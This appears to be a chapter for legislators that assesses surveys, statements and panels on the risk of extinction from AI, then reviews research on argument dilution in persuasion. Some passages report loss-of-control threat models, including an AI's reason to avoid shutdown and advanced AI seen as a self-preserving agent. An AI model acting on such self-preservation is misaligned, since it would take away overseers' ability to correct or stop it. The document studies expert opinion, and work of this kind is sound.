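A legislator who wants to know what the wider field thinks can start with surveys. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers about the future of AI four times since 2016. Claims that AI researchers put the chance of human extinction at 5% or 10% almost certainly come from these surveys.

### Where the 10% comes from

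For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in five leading AI conferences and one journal. It offered payment and described the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions about risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

About half of these researchers were asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The others answered one of two variants. The variant with a hundred-year limit also had a median of 5%, while the one that asked specifically about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI had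 a median of 10%. The 10% and 5% medians are inconsistent as a pair of forecasts, because extinction by one route cannot be likelier than extinction by any route. Different people answered each question, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but wording alone can evidently move the median from 5% to 10%.

AI Impacts collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. On the general question, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two points, to 18.3%. People asked for a small probability tend to pick a round number, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them change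 their minds.

Researchers' estimates varied widely, and the profession has not settled on 10%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The pattern is roughly what you would get if five researchers answered 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, for a median of 10% and a mean of 18.2%.

People also change what the figure means when they repeat it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to end in catastrophe, told TVW that the median researcher sees about "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if development continues. The survey question also covered futures in which people are alive but permanently powerless, and nobody knows how respondents divided their estimates between the two outcomes. Nor did the question specify that development continues.

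Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted did not respond. Critics suspect that worried researchers were more willing to take part. The FAQ contains a good counterargument for the 2023 round. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median risk estimate as everyone else, 5%.

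This makes it unlikely that activists produced the result, but it doesn't show what the people who didn't reply think. In the latest round, about 760 respondents put the risk at 10% or more, which is 4% of the addresses on the list. Some of the 90% who didn't reply would surely have done the same, but a minister who tells parliament that half of AI researchers see a one-in-ten risk is assuming that the people who didn't reply resemble the people who did.

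Some respondents dislike the surveys they answered. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that he regretted taking part because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that there should be at least one survey on whether researchers take the risk seriously. Both points seem partly right. Two researchers can both answer 10% and agree about very little if one is thinking of engineered viruses and the other of runaway machines.

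The least reliable answers are about dates. The median researcher gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for even odds was 2098. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

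The questions that require no forecast may be more useful to a policymaker. When asked what speed of global AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of the researchers chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Most of the respondents would therefore support a legislator who proposes funding for safety research, though they are divided over a slowdown.

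### Why researchers differ

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to find out what explains experts' risk estimates. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied, again about 10%. They rated nine statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

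The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents see AI as a tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others see advanced AI as an agent that will try to preserve itself. Respondents' views on how soon to build AGI correlated closely with their cluster.

Field's results also show how easily campaigners and sceptics could each quote such a survey in support of their view. Of his respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Those answers are consistent, since one can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it.

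In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers here to a capable agent's reason to avoid being switched off, which is the fifth step in the case for loss of control. Respondents who knew the idea were more worried, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

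The evidence for that is thin. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The causation could easily run the other way, since a researcher who finds the whole subject far-fetched has no reason to study its vocabulary. Field also had respondents read one of four short texts, three warning about dangerous technology and one an ordinary technology article for comparison. None had a clear effect on opinions, although only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and a few minutes' reading is a weak test. Sceptics could add that the most worried respondents knew slightly less than the others about the engineering of real systems.

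### Who counts as an expert

The safety researchers in Field's sample gave an average of 1.57 out of 5 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Academics gave 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. These numbers are rough, because there were at most ten safety researchers (their averages are all consistent with a group of exactly seven) and most had come through the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Still, anyone who organises a survey can change its result considerably by deciding how many people to invite from each group.

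No group of experts is a neutral choice for a survey or panel. AI safety attracts people who think AI is dangerous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many optimists, because people go into AI expecting great things from it. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, academics became cautious after the "AI winters", when grand promises had ruined the field's reputation, and learned to stress results over predictions.

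Staff at the leading companies know the newest systems best, but they also have the most money at stake. The AI Impacts survey probably reaches too few of them because their employers now publish less. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some gave very high estimates of the risk, including Geoffrey Irving, who put the chance of extinction at about half. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented.

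A team at University College London surveyed over 4,000 researchers and asked an open question about their main concern. Only 3% named existential risk, a result Karanam reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. AI Impacts points out that the response rate was 4%. The result is compatible with AI Impacts' own survey, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation as her main concern, since misinformation is already here. In AI Impacts' survey, too, more respondents thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years (83%) than thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals (46%).

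The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month. It compares their answers with those of the general public and of "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Many of the questions will be settled within a few years, so the institute can score the answers, which is close to what Alvin Goldman wanted from a track record.

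Superforecasters have rated the risk of extinction from AI lower than AI specialists have, but they do not always expect slower technical progress. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. In spring 2026, the superforecasters on the institute's new panel expected faster technical progress than the experts did. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the public by 2037, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

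Even a careful panel's results can be hard to report accurately. When the panel launched, the institute announced that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objected that this misdescribed the question, which had asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each scenario as the best match. An expert who expects 23% of the panel to pick "rapid" has not necessarily given that scenario a 23% chance.

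### When two numbers describe different things

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and many people learned for the first time that AI researchers share estimates of the probability of human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher" and reported that lawmakers were among those now asking about these estimates. The estimates often refer to different events and time periods, and rest on different assumptions.

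*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no date for his 50% estimate, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that the chance of extinction within the next decade was above 10%, but the summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which ends several years earlier.

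Expert surveys use the word "catastrophic" for very different levels of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in a Delphi study, a method in which people answer several rounds of questions and see the group's results between rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. The examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and one bad hurricane can cause losses that large. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that in the same year the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people.

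| Who answered | What would happen | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers (Portfolio) | Extinction or similar permanent loss of power | No date | Median 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, beforehand (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | The same, with a note that development is "unimpeded" | No date | Median between 40% and 60% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
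| 272 experts (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Evan Hubinger (L.A. Times) | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |

Small polls make this even harder. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey in which almost 40% of 103 researchers wanted slower development. Even if the publication Cybernews had chosen those researchers at random, the true share could have been ten points higher or lower.

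A staffer who asks a chatbot instead will probably get 10% again. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveys 241 models and warns that their answers probably echo the published polls.

### What a signature shows

A joint statement does not give probabilities. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared in a single sentence that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but LeCun did not.

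The sentence is short and gives no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% this century and someone who thinks it is 50% this decade can both agree that it belongs on the list with pandemics. A signature shows only that the signer was willing to be seen taking the risk seriously. This is useful to know, especially about the head of an AI company, who might have been expected to keep quiet. But it is less informative if, as some critics suspected, company heads had something to gain from describing their products as powerful enough to end the world.

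The statement's signatories included more than 300 AI scientists, according to *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the signatories' warnings deserve to be taken seriously because so many are leading experts, and many are independent of the industry. That conclusion is modest enough to be safe, but the list can't show what most researchers believe, because nobody knows how many people saw the statement and declined to sign it. Most of the roughly 20,000 people on AI Impacts' mailing list didn't sign, but that doesn't show they are sceptical.

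Sceptics have gathered signatures too. In July 2023 the British Computer Society published a letter, signed by more than 1,300 people, that called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. That October LeCun and more than a thousand others signed a statement organised by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which argued that openness makes AI safer and warned against tight control by a few companies. These signature counts do not settle the dispute. The Computer Society's signatories came from across the IT profession, and few specialised in advanced AI. The Mozilla statement disputes a proposed remedy more than the danger itself, so a person could consistently sign both it and the sentence on extinction.

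The superintelligence statement of October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". It was organised by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but the company heads who had signed the 2023 statement did not. Evidently many people who will call a risk a global priority won't support a particular way of dealing with it, so a policymaker shouldn't treat signatures on the 2023 statement as support for the ban.

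The consensus condition also means that the ban would stay in place as long as Bengio and LeCun disagree about control, because the field would have no broad consensus. The statement's supporters would say that society treats new medicines the same way. LeCun could reply that nobody can prove a machine safe before anyone has designed it, and that a research ban would prevent the work that might produce agreement.

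Some groups have published longer joint papers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) has Hinton, Bengio and scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among its co-authors. A paper can include the conditions and reasons that a one-sentence statement leaves out, and this one shows that people at competing companies can agree on more than a single sentence. But few legislators will read such a paper, and because the co-authors chose one another, it can't show what the rest of the field thinks.

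### Panels that governments appoint

Governments have tried to avoid relying on self-selected authors by nominating experts themselves. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and whose second edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contribute, including specialist writers and an advisory panel. The panel's members, nominated by over 30 countries and by bodies such as the European Union and the United Nations, comment on drafts, but the writers and the chair decide on the text. The report reviews the evidence and does not recommend policies.

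Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes the range of opinion. Its first edition said that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see it as a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so great. This description is honest, but it doesn't much help a legislator who already knew that experts disagreed, because she can't tell how many hold each view or which of them have the better reasons. The report is more useful to her on narrower questions, such as what current systems can do and how well particular safeguards work, where a hundred specialists can often agree.

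Sceptics will object that Bengio, one of the two men in the dispute, chairs the panel that describes it. The nominated members offer some protection, since many governments are keener on AI's economic benefits than on restricting it. But a chair can influence what a report emphasises, and readers who distrust Bengio cannot easily tell how much he did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites AI Impacts' 2023 survey, so a lobbyist who presents the two as separate authorities is partly counting the same evidence twice.

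In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The secretary-general proposes its 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. They serve for three years and do not represent their governments. The panel will publish a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. Its members come from a wider range of countries than those of most AI bodies, which should help in countries that see AI safety as a concern of rich ones. The panel is also more exposed to politics, and the United States voted against the appointments in February 2026. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the obvious model for both panels, but it had a scientific consensus to report, while experts still disagree about catastrophic AI risk.

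### Does it help to tell people what experts think?

Consensus messaging means telling an audience what share of experts agree in order to change its beliefs. Most research on it concerns climate change. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that people are causing climate change. They used the results to develop the gateway belief model, in which people first raise their estimate of how many scientists agree, then become more convinced and more worried themselves, and finally support public action more.

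Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, reanalysed the data and argued that only the first step had clearly happened. People who had just read "97%" gave a higher estimate of how many scientists agree, but their own beliefs about the climate hardly differed from those of people who had read something else. A 2022 review by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues, covering 43 experiments, reached a result between the two. On average, consensus messages raised the audience's estimate of agreement by about half a standard deviation and its belief in the facts by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Other experiments have found that some listeners resent such messages as pressure, and that people with strong party loyalties may ignore them.

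*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which consensus messages increased people's support for AI research and their willingness to raise awareness. The messages worked indirectly, by making people think that more scientists agreed, which was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope. The effect also depended on whether people thought scientists could work together effectively.

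The study concerned AI that benefits society, so it doesn't show what would happen if a campaigner told people that many researchers fear extinction. That message would presumably frighten people, which might motivate them or make them stop listening. No published experiment seems to have tested such a message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured opinions about extinction, but it tested the effect of an entire event on an audience already far more worried than AI researchers are.

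An honest consensus message about extinction would also be hard to write. On climate, 97% of experts accept a single claim. The nearest equivalent for AI is that half of the researchers who answered a survey gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad, while nearly half gave less. The broadest agreement is on the milder claim that the world needs more research on AI safety, so a campaigner who wants to say truthfully that most experts agree would have to use that claim instead.

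### Two opposite readings of the disagreement

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think policymakers should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a probability needs some basis, such as the past accidents a car insurer can count or the laws of physics an astronomer uses to calculate an asteroid's path. Extinction by AI has never happened and no theory predicts it, so in their view the estimates are personal judgments that look like measurements. They add that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch does not meet this requirement.

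In their view, a good forecasting record does not make the estimates trustworthy, because it is weak evidence of accuracy on rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.01%. Even if the first is right, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 happens, in which case the second will have the better score. So the superforecasters' 0.38% may be no more trustworthy than the specialists' 3%.

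Changes in question wording moved one survey forecast by 56 years and another from 5% to 10%. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC "nobody knows how to estimate it" and, in the same interview, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put the risk by 2050 at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group said too little is known to give a figure. A survey that requires a number records an estimate such as 5% or 10% even from people in that third group.

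Grace answers in the AI Impacts FAQ that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that leaves AI alone is guessing that the danger is small, whether or not it writes down a figure, and the rough guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She recommends treating the forecasts as a reason for more careful study, and doesn't claim that they are reliable.

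Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right that legislators can't use any of these surveys for the decisions that would matter most, such as whether to pass a costly rule that is worthwhile at a 10% risk but not at 1%. But their argument undermines LeCun's estimate of nearly zero just as much, because no accident statistics or theory support that estimate either. Even when a survey can't predict the future, it can correct false beliefs about researchers, such as that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction or that the field wants to stop.

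Yudkowsky and Soares draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same disagreement. They write that experts in a mature field don't argue about whether a machine will kill everyone, so the dispute is a sign that AI is still immature. They concede that immaturity is usually reassuring, since physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a bomb. But they say AI is different because companies grow their systems through training and can make them more capable every year without understanding how they work. They compare this to physicists who can't agree on how their devices operate and keep setting off larger explosions.

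The likelihood ratio that Goldman applied to experts also works here. The test is whether researchers would be more likely to disagree if advanced AI were dangerous than if it were safe. In a young field they would probably disagree in both cases. In the 1970s biologists disagreed about whether combining genes from different species might create new diseases, and the epidemics some feared never came. So the dispute is weak evidence that AI will be catastrophic, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it doesn't establish their thesis. Their main evidence that eminent researchers tend to agree with them is that two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award are alarmed, but three people are a very small sample.

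Yudkowsky and Soares are more convincing when they say that disagreement among scientists isn't evidence of safety. Officials may be tempted to wait until the scientists settle the dispute, which would be sensible if nobody could build a dangerous system before the field understood it. If LeCun is right about guardrails, the field would understand such systems in time, but Bengio thinks they may well be built first. Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that Bengio is right about this for the disagreement to be as worrying as they say.

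## When a few arguments persuade better than many

People who brief a policymaker on AI risk have to decide how many arguments to present. Someone who shares Bengio's fears can cite loss of control, engineered viruses, cyberattacks and several other dangers, and someone who shares LeCun's confidence has about as many reasons for calm. Psychologists have found that adding arguments sometimes helps and sometimes does harm, depending mostly on how good the arguments are and how closely the listener examines them.

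### Adding and averaging

Suppose a listener would rate three arguments 9, 8 and 3 out of 10 if she heard each one alone. If she judges a case by adding the ratings, all three arguments score 20 and the first two score 17, so the speaker should use all three. If she averages the ratings, all three score 6.7 and the first two score 8.5, so the speaker should drop the weak one.

People often judge a case as if they were averaging the strength of its arguments, so adding weak points to strong ones can make the whole case less convincing. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley named this the dilution effect in 1981, after experiments with irrelevant details. In the design described in *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), people guessed a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. They guessed confidently when they knew nothing else about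 him. When they also learned useless facts, such as how many plants he kept, their guesses moved back towards the average grade.

Evidence that favours neither side can wrongly make people less confident in a conclusion, as James Shanteau found in a 1975 experiment. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and another held the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each bead back, and people estimated the chance that it was the mostly white box. Their average estimate was 69% after two white beads, 64% after another white bead and a red one, and 61% after a second such pair. The correct answer was 84% throughout, because a pair with one bead of each colour is equally likely to come from either box.

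Advocates are more likely to pad their case with minor points than with irrelevant ones. Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012), in *The Presenter's Paradox*, found that minor additions can also weaken a package, and that the people who make them don't expect this. People assembling a package add up the value of its parts, while people judging it average them. In one experiment, people who imagined buying an iPod with a cover would pay $242 on average, but only $177 if the package also included a free song. Eleven of the 12 people asked to make the package look more valuable included the song. In another, 25 of 29 government employees choosing a penalty for littering preferred a $750 fine with two hours of community service to the fine alone. But students who each saw only one of the penalties rated the fine alone as more severe, at 5.83 on a seven-point scale against 5.22 for the fine with community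 service.

In *“Top 10” reasons*, Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014) tested whether public campaigns persuade better with a few reasons than with a long list. They used ten reasons to quit smoking published by the US National Institutes of Health, which ranged from heart attacks to better-smelling clothes. Among 34 smokers, those who read only the two strongest reasons rated their inclination to quit at 5.4 out of 7, and those who read all ten rated it at 3.9. Among 107 students given reasons to vote, intention to vote was 6.3 with three reasons and 5.5 with ten. In a test of reasons to attend the University of Michigan, the best reason alone scored 4.5, while the full list of ten, which ended with never running out of coffee houses, scored 4.0. Yet 83% of the Michigan students who took the advertiser's role wanted to print all ten.

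The true effects are probably smaller than reported. The smokers had smoked for about 22 years on average, so it is hard to believe that deleting eight sentences raised their inclination to quit by a point and a half. The samples were small, about one student in 15 answered the invitation to the voting study, and most of the differences were only just statistically significant. Results like these tend to shrink when researchers repeat the experiment with more people.

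*The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) provides better evidence, from six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In one, 804 people listened to a real advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard all 78 seconds, and the other half heard a version without the three seconds that mentioned minor side effects (nausea, dry mouth and constipation). Those who heard the full version rated the drug's side effects as less severe, at 5.43 out of 7 against 5.62. They also remembered more of the serious side effects, so inattention doesn't explain the lower rating.

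The pooled effect was small but believable, at 0.285 of a standard deviation. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had seen only the serious side effects would give the higher severity rating about 58% of the time. Sivanathan and Kakkar found that the longer list had no direct effect on how attractive the drugs seemed, only an indirect link through the lower severity ratings. A legislator who hears a case padded with weak arguments might likewise think it somewhat weaker and still vote the same way.

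Their last experiment suggests a remedy. People read about a fictional sleeping drug with four serious side effects, including suicidal thoughts, and two minor ones. Readers rated the side effects 5.52 for severity when all six appeared in a plain list, 5.85 when only the four serious ones appeared, and 5.84 when all six appeared with the serious ones in large red type. So a speaker may be able to include minor points without weakening the case much if the listener can see at once which points matter.

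### How strong an extra argument has to be

Averaging can't be literally true in general, because it implies that a speaker should only ever use one argument. A 9 and an 8, for example, average less than a 9 alone. Tetlock and Boettger also gave some students further good reasons to expect high or low grades, and their predictions became more extreme, though the change was too small to be statistically reliable for students who answered anonymously.

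Norman Anderson, the psychologist most closely associated with the averaging model, dealt with this by treating the listener's starting opinion as one more item in the average. Suppose she starts at a neutral 5 and gives every item equal weight. One argument rated 9 brings her to 7, and a second rated 8 brings her to 7.3. A third rated 3 lowers her to 6.3. Ten arguments rated 9 would instead have brought her to 8.6. An additional argument therefore moves her up if its rating is higher than her current opinion and down if it is lower.

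On this account, there is no fixed limit on the number of arguments, and a campaigner with five excellent ones should use all five. But few people have five excellent arguments for any position, and people making a case are poor judges of which of their own arguments are weak.

Other explanations of dilution lead to slightly different advice. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that listeners assume whatever a speaker mentions is relevant, as they ordinarily do in conversation. A legislator who hears a weak point might then reasonably suppose that the speaker thinks it important, and doubt the rest. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, conclude from two experiments that irrelevant details weaken a prediction about a person when they make him look less typical of a category, and can strengthen it when they make him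 look more typical. If so, a detail that makes AI risk resemble a film plot would weaken the case more than an equally irrelevant one that makes it resemble an ordinary engineering failure, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The effect of adding arguments also depends on whether the listener can compare the case with another. In the presenter's paradox experiments, presenters saw both packages and evaluators saw only one. *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* (Weaver and Garcia) reports four studies in which people averaged when they judged a package on its own and added when they saw two side by side. *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited* (Krüger et al., 2014) reports three experiments in which people liked a bundle more when they could compare it directly with the same product without the extra, perhaps because the comparison drew their attention to the extra.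 An MP in a private meeting hears one case on its own, so is more likely to average, which lets weak arguments dilute strong ones. A committee clerk who compares two written submissions may be more impressed by the longer one.

### Who counts the arguments and who weighs them

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that people examine arguments carefully only if they are both motivated and able to. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) illustrates motivation by contrasting buying a house with buying detergent. People who lack either motivation or ability rely on cues that are easier to judge, such as the speaker's reputation or the number of points. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) suggests that the second cue comes from experience, since people may learn to treat length as a sign of strength if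 the strong messages they have encountered were usually long and detailed.

Petty and Cacioppo tested this in 1984 with a proposal to make students pass a comprehensive examination. Some students read three strong arguments for it, such as that the university would earn the highest rating from a national accrediting board. Others read nine specious ones, such as that examining graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination. Half the students believed the exams would begin the following year, and half believed they would begin in ten years. Weaver and colleagues report that the three strong arguments were more persuasive to students who expected to take the exams, while the nine specious ones were more persuasive to students who would have left long before the exams began.

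A busy legislator who regards advanced AI as a problem for some later parliament resembles the students with ten years to spare. A thick dossier might well impress her, whatever is in it. An aide who covers technology and has an afternoon to read the dossier resembles the students who faced the exams, and would hold its weak points against it. The legislator will often hand the dossier to the aide before she does anything, so a campaigner with nine bad arguments could get a friendly meeting and then lose the aide's support.

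The same difference appears in Weaver and colleagues' study of reasons to exercise. Students who enjoyed thinking hard reported a stronger intention to exercise after three reasons (5.0 out of 7) than after ten (3.7). Those who didn't enjoy it reported a slightly stronger intention after ten, but with only 54 students in the analysis, that could easily be chance.

Unlike both groups of students, legislators have to defend their opinions afterwards. Tetlock and Boettger tested the effect of this on 160 students, some of whom answered in confidence while others expected to explain their judgments in a recorded interview. The university's average grade was about 3.0 points, so the distance between a student's prediction and 3.0 showed how much weight the student gave the evidence. Irrelevant facts cut this distance from 0.58 to 0.32 points among students who answered in confidence, and from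 0.62 to 0.11 among those who expected the interview.

The students who expected an interview worked harder, and the extra effort led them to draw conclusions from irrelevant details. One took the fact that the student being judged had never dated anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, and therefore of poor grades. But those who expected an interview also responded more to extra relevant evidence, moving to 0.78, compared with 0.67 for those whose answers were confidential. Each group had only ten students, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern held in a second scenario. It suggests that someone who must answer to voters could be unusually sensitive to padding and also to a second good reason.

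Some experiments found no advantage in a short list. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, while the number made no difference for students who didn't expect to discuss it. This is compatible with Petty and Cacioppo's result, though it looks like the reverse, if Chaiken's extra arguments were good. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) compared nine arguments with three and made some students care about the issue by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. The arguments were of middling quality, and their number had no significant overall effect on any measure.

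In 2019 the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues tested the related concern that too many counterarguments against a doubtful claim might backfire and strengthen people's belief in it. They found no such effect. Their result is a good reason to distrust any general rule that shorter lists persuade better, and it fits the idea that adding arguments does harm mainly when the added ones are weaker.

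None of these experiments tested arguments about catastrophic AI risk or used legislators as the audience. The participants most like legislators were the 29 government employees who chose the littering penalty, but they acted as presenters. Most of the others were students or paid online survey respondents. The findings may apply to legislators, since legislators have ordinary human memories and habits, but they hear far more sales pitches than students do and may have learned to discount them.

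### When an opponent answers

A legislator who hears a case for regulating AI may then hear from a technology firm, which will attack the weakest point. Suppose that each argument independently has a 90% chance of surviving attack, and that one visible failure discredits the whole set. The chance that every argument survives is then 73% (0.9³) for a set of three, but only 35% (0.9¹⁰) for a set of ten.

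Now suppose that a failed argument does no harm, each argument independently has a 30% chance of convincing the listener, and one is enough. Three arguments succeed 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and ten succeed 97% of the time. Both calculations are correct, so the choice between a short list and a long one depends on which assumptions fit the occasion.

Most occasions probably fall between the two. Suppose each argument has a 30% chance of convincing the listener, a 10% chance of failing so visibly that it discredits the rest, and a 60% chance of doing neither. The speaker succeeds if at least one argument convinces the listener and none discredits the rest. The probability of this with *n* arguments is 0.9ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ. The table compares this case with one in which the chance of a damaging failure is only 2%.

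| Number of arguments | Success if each has a 10% chance of a damaging failure | Success if each has a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 51% | 63% |
| 4 | 53% | 71% |
| 5 | 51% | 76% |
| 8 | 41% | 81% |
| 10 | 34% | 80% |

Four arguments are best at the higher failure rate, though three or five are nearly as good, and eight are best at the lower rate. These inputs are invented, and the table overstates the value of long lists because every argument in it is equally good, whereas speakers normally start with their best ones. If the fourth argument has only a 10% chance of convincing and a 30% chance of failing badly, adding it to the first three cuts the chance of success from 51% to 38%.

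Whether one bad argument discredits the others depends largely on what the listener infers from it. Weaver and colleagues say that people who hear a specious argument naturally infer that the speaker doesn't know the subject and is probably wrong about the rest. The danger is greatest with claims that anyone can check. A campaigner who tells a committee that half of all AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction may be told that most of the researchers contacted for the survey never answered, and that the question also covered outcomes in which people survive. A sceptic who repeats LeCun's 2022 claim about objects on tables may find that someone tests it on a chatbot. Neither mistake tells us much about whether people can control advanced AI, but a listener who can't judge the technical dispute may reasonably trust the speaker less because of it.

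A speaker can limit the damage from a failed argument by saying in advance which points are central and which are tentative. An opponent gains little by refuting a point that the speaker already called speculative. In a private meeting there may be no opponent at all, which favours the more generous assumptions. But García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are usually too polite to say that they find something stupid, so a campaigner may not notice when an argument fails.

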